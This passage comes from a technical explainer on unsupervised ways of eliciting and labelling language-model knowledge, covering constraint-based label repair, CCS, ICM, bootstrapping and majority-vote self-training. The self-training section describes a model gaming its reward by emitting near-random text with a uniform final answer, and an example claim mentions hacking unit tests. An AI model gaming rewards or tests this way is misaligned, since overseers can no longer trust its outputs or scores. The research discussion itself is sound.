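Accepting a claim multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and rejecting it divides them by 4, so an accepted claim is 16 times as likely to be the correct one as a rejected claim. If the model accepts k of the four claims, each accepted claim is correct with probability 16 / (16k + 4 − k).

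| Claims accepted | Share of groups | Chance that each accepted claim is correct | Chance that each rejected claim is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – | 25% |
| 1 | 49% | 84% | 5% |
| 2 | 33% | 47% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 33% | 2% |
| 4 | 1% | 25% | – |

When the model accepts two claims in the same group, confidence in each falls from 57% to 47%. Averaged over all groups, accepted claims are still right 57% of the time. The constraint separates the more reliable labels from the less reliable ones without changing any of them.

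The 84% depends on the promise that one claim is correct. Suppose that one group in five contains no correct claim. The model accepts exactly one claim in such a group with probability 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.4096, almost as often as in the other groups, and that claim is always wrong. The chance that a lone accepted claim is correct drops to

(0.8 × 0.4096) / (0.8 × 0.4864 + 0.2 × 0.4096) = 70%

where 0.4864 is the probability of a lone acceptance in a group that does contain a correct claim. When the model rejects all four, there is now an even chance that the group has no correct claim.

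Correlated mistakes within a group cause a similar problem. If a model reads "sells three quarters" as "keeps three quarters", that one error will make it reject 16 and accept 28, and its labels will still satisfy the constraint. If every group has a correct claim and the model misreads one group in ten this way, a lone accepted claim is right about 69% of the time instead of 84%.

### Repairing the labels

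A user can also change labels by applying a constraint. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues did this for each maths problem in GSM8K in a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, using a truth score for each claim. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines such a score as the log probability of the positive answer minus that of the negative one. A score of zero means that the model gives "true" and "false" equal probability.

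1. Find the solution with the highest truth score.
2. If that score is above zero, mark the solution true, along with every other solution that gives the same number.
3. Mark all the remaining solutions false.
4. If no score is above zero, mark every solution false.

The rule combines "at most one true" with "equivalent answers share a label". These invented scores for four baker solutions show its effect (the pupil who got 34 forgot to subtract the rolls sold):

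| Final answer | Truth score | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2 | true | true |
| 16 | −0.3 | false | true |
| 28 | 0.5 | true | false |
| 34 | −0.8 | false | false |

The rule corrects two labels, so all four are now right. If the solution ending in 28 had scored 1.3, the rule would have marked it true and both solutions ending in 16 false, reducing the number of right labels from two to one. The rule makes the other labels in the group consistent with the model's most confident judgement, whether or not that judgement is right.

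The second step can also conflict with the correct labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), whose datasets Shrivastava and colleagues reused, counted a GSM8K solution as correct only if its intermediate steps were also right. A solution that reaches the right number through wrong steps should therefore be labeled "false", but the rule gives it the same label as a sound solution.

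Shrivastava and colleagues adapted the rule to three other datasets. Alpaca contains pairs of chatbot responses that people ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, the model scores both "A is better" and "B is better", and the rule marks the higher-scoring claim true, even if both scores are below zero. If the model leans towards "true" in general, both scores rise, so the bias largely cancels out. The rule works the same way on pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. The third dataset, TruthfulQA, contains questions that invite common misconceptions and is discussed separately below.

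They tested the repaired labels by using them to teach the base models Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the rest. The table compares the results with those from correct labels. Fine-tuning means further training on the labels, and bootstrapping means using the labels from one round as prompt examples in the next.

| Dataset | Constraint used in the repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | At most one number true, same number same label | Fine-tuning on repaired zero-shot labels almost matched correct labels |
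| Alpaca | Exactly one of two comparisons true | Fine-tuning on repaired zero-shot labels almost matched correct labels |
| TruthfulQA | Grouping by correct label | Fine-tuning on repaired zero-shot labels fell short of correct labels |
| Blog authors | Exactly one of two comparisons true | Prompting with repaired, bootstrapped labels matched correct labels |

Repair and bootstrapping together closed 83–100% of the accuracy gap between zero-shot prompts and prompts with many correctly labelled examples, and 91–99% of the gap in fine-tuning. The constraints account for only part of this improvement, because examples with random labels already closed 53–93% of the gap in prompting and 62–96% in fine-tuning. On Alpaca, random labels worked about as well in a prompt as correct ones, so better labels could add little.

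The results also came from small training sets of about 2,000 items. Training with correct labels on about 30,000 items raised accuracy by roughly another ten percentage points. The methods that did not use correct labels improved less, and in most cases not at all. Some of their runs fell to 50–55% accuracy.

### The score that breaks ties

When a model accepts both 16 and 28, the constraint shows that at least one of the labels is wrong, but not which one to change. The rule uses the truth score, an internal signal, to choose which claim to keep. In the four-claim example, this choice matters more than the constraint does. Before any repair, 80% of the labels are right. Keeping one of the accepted claims at random and marking the others false would raise this to 82%. Using a score that always picked the correct claim whenever the model had accepted it would raise it to 93%.

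A user who sees only the model's replies can replace the truth score with the share of prompts under which the model accepts each claim. If the model accepts the answer 16 under nine prompts out of ten and 28 under six, the user keeps 16. If it accepts both under all ten, the answers tie and the user has no good reason to choose either, so it is safer to leave the group unlabelled or pass it to a person.

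### When there is only one candidate

The rule can only be applied to competing answers, and a user often has only one answer to judge. For this reason, when Shrivastava and colleagues compared methods, they used the rule only to correct the training labels and tested each model on single items without it. Each problem in their GSM8K test set had one right and one wrong solution, so choosing the higher-scoring one would have used knowledge that a real user lacks. Canavan and colleagues likewise filtered GSM8K to one right and one wrong solution per problem, which requires an answer key.

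One solution is to have the model write the rival claims, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) do in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* to correct overconfidence. They suspect that a model that knows little about a topic will tend to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. For example, a model that has never seen the name Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990.

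Their method asks for the model's confidence in the original claim, c₀, and in each rival, cᵢ. It then divides:

corrected confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ)

The weights wᵢ account for duplicates and are 1 for rivals that are entirely distinct. Suppose a model gives confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to the answers 16, 28, 34 and 6 rolls. The confidences add up to 2.0, so the corrected confidence in 16 is 0.9/2.0 = 0.45. Dividing by the sum assumes that the same factor inflates every confidence in the group, so that the factor cancels.

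The maximum with 1 is for groups in which the model gives every claim a low value. If the model gave 0.3 to the original claim and 0 to every rival, dividing by the sum alone would raise the 0.3 to 1, whereas taking the maximum keeps it at 0.3.

The model must judge each claim in a separate prompt. If it sees the candidates together, it can adjust its confidences to add up to 100%, which hides any conflict between its judgments. Such conflicts can help identify wrong answers. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the total confidence tended to be higher for questions the model had answered wrongly.

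Dividing by the total raised the AUROC of Qwen3-8B's confidence from 0.817 to 0.853 and lowered its calibration error from 0.240 to 0.171. Averaging the result with the agreement rate from repeated sampling gave an AUROC of 0.879 and a calibration error of 0.097. Repeated sampling alone gave 0.785 and 0.236 with ten samples, and drawing a hundred samples hardly improved these results.

Those confidences came from token probabilities. The researchers also tried a version that needs only text, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The table compares this version with repeated sampling.

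| Model | Calibration error: repeated sampling → with rivals | AUROC: repeated sampling → with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.220 → 0.161 | 0.750 → 0.605 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.170 → 0.079 | 0.748 → 0.697 |

The scores were closer to the true accuracy but ranked the answers less well, so repeated sampling was the better external signal here for choosing which labels to trust.

### How the answer key leaked into TruthfulQA

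A constraint is free of ground truth only if someone can write it without knowing the correct labels. The constraint used for TruthfulQA does not meet this condition. Wen and colleagues describe it as "two different answers cannot both be True". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, however, the scheme groups the answers to each question by their correct labels, then requires the same predicted label within a group and opposite labels across groups. Shrivastava and colleagues kept this scheme so that their results would be comparable, and describe the label leak in an appendix.

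One example is the question "What is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government?" Four of the answers name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and all four have the same correct label. A person without the answer key would know only that at most one of them can be true, which leaves five possible label patterns (all false, or exactly one true). The scheme allows only two patterns, all true or all false. The four answers contradict one another, so they cannot all be true, and under the scheme they must all be false. The grouping and simple logic therefore determine the labels without any judgement from the model.

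The leak also helps when logic alone does not settle the matter. If a model has learned that London hosts the British government, it will reject that answer, and the scheme then rejects the other three, even if the model is uncertain about Saint Petersburg. Every answer to a question is tied to the others, so only one decision remains per question.

In an invented case, a question has five answers and a model judges each one correctly 70% of the time, independently. With the leaked grouping, all five judgements bear on the same two-way choice. The majority would be right 84% of the time, and all five labels would then be correct, so the leak would inflate accuracy from 70% to 84%.

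Results on TruthfulQA that rely on this grouping therefore provide little evidence about what constraints can do without an answer key. They may also provide little evidence about the stated rule. That rule would be wrong for this dataset anyway, because a question about a misconception can have several true answers with different content.

### When a group does not have one true answer

Even professionally written groups often break the assumption that exactly one answer is correct. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, contain errors. It found faults in 57% of the virology questions it analysed, including several correct options in 4% and unclear wording in 14%. About a third had the wrong option marked correct, which misleads anyone using the answer key but does not by itself break the assumption.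 *Before They Can Solve* (2026) describes an automated review of 1,682 multiple-choice questions about software. The review judged that in 43.2% of them the official answer was not the one correct option.

The simplest failure is a group with no correct candidate. For example, one of the software questions asks how a dataset was processed, but the official answer recommends reinstalling a software package. To check for this, a user can show the model all the options and tell it to write "none" if the correct answer is missing, as *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) does. For the baker problem, the user could also have the model work out the answer without seeing the pupils' answers, then check whether its result is among them. If either check raises doubt, "at most one true" is the safer constraint.

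Some groups have several correct candidates. Asked how to find three quarters of 24, one pupil may divide by 4 and multiply by 3, and another may multiply by 0.75. Both are right, but a rule that allows only one true answer will mark one of them false. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* screens for this by telling a model the intended answer and asking whether any other candidate is also fully correct, not just related or partly true. Without an answer key, the user can ask of each pair of candidates whether both could be correct at once, and treat them as rivals only if they could not.

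A rule that compares text can also treat two wordings of the same answer as different answers. If one pupil writes "16" and another "sixteen", the rule will mark at least one of them false. *Before They Can Solve* found a question where option A was marked correct and option C incorrect, although the two were identical. Dividing by total confidence has the same problem. If a model gives 0.9 to both "16" and "sixteen", each would end up with 0.5.

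Numerical answers can be compared once they are all in the same format. For text, Wang and Stengel-Eskin use a small model that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. Two identical rivals each get half weight, so together they count once, and a rival that does not contradict the original claim gets a weight near zero. Without these weights, the AUROC of the divided confidence for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.853 to 0.778, and its calibration error rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

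Finally, the correct answer may depend on a time or place that the question leaves out. If the baker problem asked only how many rolls she has, the answers 24, 6 and 16 would each be right at some point in the day. A commenter on the LessWrong post *unsupervised elicitation of language models* quotes a TruthfulQA answer of this kind, "It depends on your current location".

*ReSTI* (2026), an audit of the benchmark STI-Bench, specifies what each question's answer refers to, including the object, the time or interval, the frame of reference and the unit, and then requires exactly one option to match. It accepted 1,782 of the 2,064 questions, some only after corrections. A quicker check is to ask whether two people in different years or countries could give different answers and both be right. If so, the user should add the missing detail to the question before comparing candidates.

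A language model that runs these checks can overlook a fault in the question for the same reason that it mislabels the claims. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used token probabilities to flag suspicious multiple-choice questions. This method found more flawed questions than a random search would have, but it missed many, so a question that passes such a check may still be faulty.

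### Claims and negations inside the model

Pairing a claim with its negation avoids most of these problems, because the user can build the pair from any clear yes-or-no question. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which works on a model's activations instead of its answers.

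For each question, they write one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average of each kind, so that the two sets no longer differ simply because of the final word. They then train a small classifier that turns each text's activations into a probability of being true. With p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, training minimises

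loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the classifier from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The forbidden patterns give higher losses, 0.65 when both probabilities are 0.1 and 1.45 when both are 0.9.

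This training uses no correct labels. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot answers adjusted to give each label equally often. A classifier trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS varied about half as much from prompt to prompt as that of the zero-shot answers. Adding wrongly answered questions to the start of the prompt cut the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%.

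Later results were less encouraging. Wen and colleagues got 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, even after choosing the network's best layer for each dataset. Canavan and colleagues point out that CCS was designed for training data with equal numbers of true and false items, which a user without labels cannot guarantee. All the methods they tested, including CCS, did significantly worse on datasets made to resemble real conditions more closely.

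The loss also leaves a basic question open. A classifier that gives 0.9 to every wrong claim and 0.1 to every right one has the same loss as one that does the opposite, so training does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever direction scored better, which requires labels. (They also suggest a way to settle the direction without labels, by using claims joined with "and".)

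Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the ambiguity extends to every yes-or-no property of the questions. For any such property, the "Yes" text can get a probability of 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not, while the "No" text gets the opposite. The two probabilities then add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero.

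They then showed that this happens in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the classifiers it trained sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

A model's answers can also satisfy a constraint and still be wrong. A model that always accepted the largest number in a group would never break the "exactly one true" constraint, and it would choose 34 for the baker. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) measured inconsistency in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against their probabilities. The profit reached 0.15 per unit staked, which means that the probabilities of a claim and its negation would add up to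 1.3 or 0.7.

Training against such bets cut the inconsistency between claims and their negations about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended with uninformative probabilities. Adding a calibration term prevented this. Even with this term, the 7B model was nearly perfectly consistent but also nearly certain on most items. A model that gives 0.99 to the false claim "She has 28 rolls" and 0.01 to its negation satisfies the constraint even though it is wrong.

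## Building a whole label set from agreement

The methods so far judge labels one at a time or in small groups, but one can also search for a whole set of labels that support one another. Suppose a model has labelled 1,000 pupils' solutions. A user can put 999 of them in a prompt with their labels and have the model label the remaining one again. If the new label differs from the old one, the old label or some of the other 999 may be wrong. A search repeats this for many solutions and changes labels until few conflicts remain.

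Using a model's own labels as examples can spread its mistakes, as the discussion of example sets explained. The search relies on right labels correcting wrong ones more often than wrong labels introduce new errors, which may not happen.

### Mutual predictability

Wen and colleagues measure how well the labels support one another with a score called mutual predictability. For a set D of items xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it is

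P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other items and their labels)

Each term comes from one prompt, with the other labelled items as examples and item i at the end. The term is zero if the model assigns probability 1 to the label yᵢ and negative otherwise. The score uses token probabilities, so it is not a purely external signal.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
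2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code. (Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works.)
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Labels of claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictory pairs |
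|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | −1.43 | 0 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | −3.43 | 0 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |

The labels in the first row fit the ordinary meaning of "harmless", so any three of them make the fourth easy to predict. The second row reverses every label. A model can pick up the reversal from the examples, but it conflicts with how people use the word in the training text, so the probabilities are lower. No single rule fits the third row, which scores worst of the four.

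The last row scores best, although its labels contradict each other. After three examples marked "true", a model will tend to mark the next one "true" as well. Giving every item the same label is therefore a cheap way to get high mutual predictability. To block it, Wen and colleagues subtract a penalty:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

Here I(D) is the number of pairs of items whose labels contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The paper describes the function behind I(D) as a check for consistent labels, but it works as a penalty only if it counts inconsistent ones. Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, as must claims 3 and 4. With α = 1, the uniform labels score −0.21 − 2 = −2.21 because they break both constraints, while the sensible labels break neither and score −0.42.

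Whether the penalty is large enough depends on α. Wen and colleagues normally start with α = 50. At that value, the uniform labels in this example would score higher (−12.3) than the sensible ones (−21.1). They found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so they also repair contradictory pairs directly.

The kind of constraint matters too. The rule for the maths problems in GSM8K, "at most one true", still lets the search mark everything false.

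### The search step by step

With two labels to choose from, 2,000 items can be labeled in 2²⁰⁰⁰ ways, far too many to score. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm by Wen and colleagues, instead builds up one label set gradually.

1. Pick eight items at random, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another item. It may already have a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled items that share a constraint with labelled ones get a higher chance of selection, for example 100 times as high.
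3. Put the other labelled items in the prompt and give the chosen item the label that the model finds most probable.
4. If this creates a contradictory pair, try every permitted combination of labels for the two items and choose the one with the highest U.
5. Compare U before and after. If it has risen, keep the new labels. If it has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep them with probability e^(Δ/T) and otherwise restore the old ones.
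6. Lower T and return to step 2.

T is called a temperature, but it is unrelated to the temperature used for sampling answers. At step n it equals 10 / (1 + 0.99 ln n), with a minimum of 0.01. Accepting some worse label sets early lets the search leave a set that no single change would improve. As T falls, the search accepts worse sets less often.

Suppose a new label has a probability of 0.9 and leaves the probabilities of the other labels unchanged. It adds a negative term to the sum, so with α = 50 it lowers U by 50 × 0.105 = 5.3. The search would keep this label 59% of the time at the first step but only 5% of the time at step 100, when T is 1.8. With α = 20, it would still keep the label 31% of the time at step 100. Wen and colleagues found that a large α usually gave better labels but, as in this example, made the search reject many new ones. They lowered α to 20 or 30 when the search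 was too slow.

The number of starting labels is a compromise between none and one for every item. With none, the model did little better than chance because it had no examples of the task. When every item started with a random or zero-shot label, the search often got stuck with a bad set.

### How good the labels are

Wen and colleagues then used the labels to teach the task to Llama base models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of the same base models taught with other labels. Each GPT-4o label is the majority vote among ten answers.

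| Dataset | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 65.2% |
| Blog authors | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% |

These results are strong for a method that was not given the answers, although the leaked grouping described earlier raises the TruthfulQA figure. Without examples, the base models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, one person labeled each pair of responses in the human training data, while the test labels were majority votes among four people. ICM therefore beat labels from individual annotators, which are noisier than those from a group.

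When all eight starting labels were wrong, the algorithm's accuracy on TruthfulQA with Llama 8B dropped only moderately, because later steps can revisit early labels. Removing the logical constraint also made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search then nearly always gave almost every item the same label.

Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. ICM's labels worked much better as prompt examples. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels more closely fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, the remaining mistakes also fit that understanding, and the model would probably repeat them when asked again.

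For long texts, which soon fill a prompt, they used a faster version based on fine-tuning. It divides the items into several groups, trains a model on the labels of all the groups but one, and has that model relabel the group left out. The most confident label in each set of related items then determines the other labels in that set. They used this version with the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses, then trained a reward model (a model that scores responses) on those labels. This reward model was 6% more accurate on average than one trained on 512 high-quality human labels, but less accurate than one trained on 5,000. The researchers then used each of the two 5,000-pair reward models to train a chat assistant, and the assistants scored equally well on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

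### What simpler methods achieve

Shrivastava and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which parts of ICM produce these gains. They used similar settings, but none of their methods searched directly for mutual predictability.

The simplest method gives the prompt examples random labels, half of them true and half false. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within one percentage point of correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, 16 correctly labelled examples raised accuracy from about 51% to 68%. Four randomly labelled examples raised it to about 61%, achieving about 59% of that gain.

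Random labels contain no information about which solutions are right, so the gain from examples with random labels must come from what else the examples show, such as the kind of text to judge and the form of the answer. Zero-shot accuracy therefore understates a base model's ability, and a large improvement over it is weak evidence that a method has found good labels.

A trailing space in the prompt can affect accuracy. Wen and colleagues ended their prompts with a space, and Llama models tend to continue such text with a number. When Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space, zero-shot accuracy rose slightly and accuracy with random examples rose more.

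The second method was bootstrapping, in three steps:

1. Label a random batch of items without examples.
2. For each item in a second batch, put eight labels from the first batch in the prompt, four true and four false.
3. Use the labels of the second batch as examples in longer prompts, with up to 128 examples.

On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level reached with correct examples, while on GSM8K accuracy took at least two rounds to improve much. Further rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points. Drawing equal numbers of true and false examples keeps the prompts from becoming uniform, but has the drawback of balanced example sets noted earlier.

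Shrivastava and colleagues also tried keeping only the most confident labels, 64 true and 64 false from each batch of 512, so that the model would label easy items first and use them to work out harder ones. After one round this helped on TruthfulQA but made little difference on GSM8K and Alpaca. After several rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping on any of the three datasets. A likely reason is that confidence was only weakly related to correctness on GSM8K and Alpaca, where the most confident quarter of the zero-shot labels was only slightly more accurate than average.

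Combining bootstrapping with logical constraints closed most or all of the gap, as described in the previous section. Anthropic reports on its alignment blog that bootstrapping often produces labels about as accurate as those from ICM. Bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly, because each new label depends on earlier ones, but it doesn't compute that score or search for better label sets.

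Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, arrived at much the same procedure from a different starting idea. Their framework, joint inference, looks for the combination of answers to all the questions that has the highest joint probability. Since testing every combination is impossible, they use two approximations. In the first, the model answers each question alone, then answers it again over several rounds, with other questions and their answers from the previous round as examples. The second trains the model to give answers to which a language model assigns a high joint probability.

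With Llama 3.1 8B, the prompting version raised accuracy by an average of 19.2 percentage points across 13 datasets, and the training version raised it by 23. The prompting version did as well as correctly labelled examples on ten of the 13. With GPT-4o, the prompting version raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points on three sets of questions about images. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and a chat model such as GPT-4o also depends less on examples.

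### Reproduction and cost

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65%, then fell to about 60%. They confirmed with the original researchers that the settings were the same, and other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would have given good labels, but finding that peak requires the correct labels.

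A separate team, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), had more success using ICM to label moral judgements with four open base models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. On 2,024 yes-or-no items from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, the labels were at least 81% accurate with every model and more accurate than those from the corresponding chat models. On another benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 65% to 86% on everyday moral questions but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two experiences was more pleasant. So ICM can work outside the original team, but the paper did not compare it with random example labels or bootstrapping, which might have produced much of the same gain.

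Another of their results shows why uniform labels are a concern. They had models judge 8,094 statements, each saying that a certain group of people has, or should have, a certain human right. ICM reduced the failure rate from 12.0% for the base models to 4.1%. But the test measures how consistently a model affirms these rights, so marking every statement true would apparently give a perfect score. ICM's tendency towards uniform labels could have produced this improvement without improving the models' moral judgement.

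ICM also takes a lot of computation. Checking one new label means recomputing the probability of every label already in the set, so the number of computations grows with the square of the number of items. If each item needed only one step, 256 items would take about 33,000 computations and 2,048 items about 2.1 million. The original experiments averaged 2.0 to 3.9 steps per item. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 items with Llama 3.1 70B on four Nvidia H200 chips. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples labelled 1,000 items from the same dataset in about 40 minutes, and with up to 32 examples it took a few minutes.

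The simple methods also gained little from larger training sets (see the previous section). Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a long training run with correct labels adds something new to the model, whereas training on the model's own labels can only bring out what is already there. They did not test ICM on the larger sets.

### Why coherent labels might be true

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when these methods should work. They define coherence much like mutual predictability, except that each label depends only on the labels before it:

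coherence = Σₙ log₂ P(yₙ | xₙ, items 1 to n − 1 and their labels)

If the model's probabilities satisfied the rules of probability exactly, this sum would be the logarithm of the joint probability of the whole label set, and the order of the items would not matter. Language models' probabilities satisfy those rules only approximately.

The two scores can be highest for different label sets. Suppose the model labels three items and gives label set A a joint probability of 0.04 and every set that differs from A in one label a probability of zero. It gives label set B, which reverses every label in A, a probability of 0.48, and gives each of the three sets that differ from B in one label a probability of 0.16.

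| Label set | Joint probability | Coherence | Probability of each label given the other two | Mutual predictability (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | −4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.48 | −1.1 | 0.75 | −1.2 |

A scores higher on mutual predictability because any two of its labels make the third certain, but the score doesn't reflect how improbable those two were to begin with. B scores higher on coherence, as it is twelve times as probable as A. Qiu and colleagues mention a similar worry in philosophy, where some argue that mutually supporting beliefs are circular.

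The negative of coherence, B bits, is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the labels with a code based on the model's predictions. Labels that follow a rule the model has learned need fewer bits than arbitrary labels. Preferring short descriptions is a form of regularisation, the machine-learning practice of favouring simpler explanations so that a method does not fit chance patterns in its data.

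Suppose someone has the correct labels for N items drawn at random. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of a label set on all the items differs from its accuracy on those N by at most

√[ (2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N ]

When a label set takes 20 bits and δ is 0.05, the limit is 48 percentage points with 100 correct labels and 15 points with 1,000. With no correct labels, it gives no guarantee.

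Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns which model's predictions to use for measuring description length. The best guarantee comes from the distribution closest to the one that produced the correct labels, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest available. The theorem applies to worst cases, where δ is extremely small. Choosing the closest distribution maximises a lower bound on accuracy, which need not make the method the most accurate in practice, as they acknowledge. They did not compare coherence with other kinds of regularisation.

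When a user has no correct labels, the theory relies on the conjecture that choosing labels that are coherent under a pretrained model has the same effect as also fitting known examples, because the model has already learned from a huge amount of text. Qiu and colleagues support this with an informal argument and expect it to hold when the number of unlabelled items is suitably matched to the relevant training data. The approach therefore depends on whether the model assigns high probability to the correct labelling. It cannot work when nothing in the model favours the user's criterion, such as a preference for poems that mention the sun.

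In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B repeatedly answer 100 GSM8K problems, using some of its current answers as examples. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, and that round typically came about halfway through. Here, too, a user would need an answer key to know when to stop. In earlier trials, some runs had settled on a narrow range of answers, so the researchers had the model generate half of its new answers using the original examples instead of the current ones.

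### When agreement becomes the target

After a search like this, agreement among the labels is no longer a test of whether they are correct. Before the search, a user could pick out the labels that had little support from the others and check them. The search changes the labels until they fit together, so a wrong label may end up with as much support as a right one. Drawing new example sets from the same labels would not help, because the search chose all of them for their agreement. Testing the labels again requires something the search did not use, such as examples labelled by a person.

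Agreement can also be used to train the model itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each maths problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and treated the most common as correct. Answers that matched it earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0, so the average reward on a problem was its agreement rate. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to make rewarded answers more likely.

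At first this worked about as well as training with correct answers. Its best accuracy on new problems matched that of training with correct answers on two of the three training sets, and was 75% as high on the third, a harder set called DAPO. But on DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This earns the full reward for the same reason that giving every item the same label scores well on mutual predictability. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of correct answers to decide when.

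Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), which mainly proposes a more stable method, majority-vote labels briefly became more accurate before their accuracy fell to zero. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that success depended on what the model had already learned. With self-generated rewards, Qwen models improved on maths and science but not on graph problems, which are rare in training text. Llama models did not improve on maths or science. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), collapse becomes more likely as the number of training problems grows, because a change learned on one problem also affects the others. This may help explain why Shrivastava and colleagues' simple methods collapsed on larger training sets. Fixing the labels in advance, instead of having the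 model produce new ones between training steps, prevented the collapse, but the extra data still brought no gain.

Even without a general collapse, training can turn a doubtful answer into a unanimous one. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model settles on a single answer to each question during majority-vote training. If two answers start out almost equally common, chance in the first few samples can put either ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. In a simulation with eight samples per step, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. The researchers also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and none of the decided answers changed afterwards. An agreement rate measured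 after such training would be close to 1 for all of these questions, including those whose answers were nearly tied at the start.

Training on majority votes often helps despite these wrong answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a reason. Each training step combines the changes suggested by many problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out. For example, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in the maths test MATH-500 before training. After 20 steps of training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66.

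The gains were still smaller than those from correct answers. The table gives the rise in accuracy on all of MATH-500 after 20 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base.

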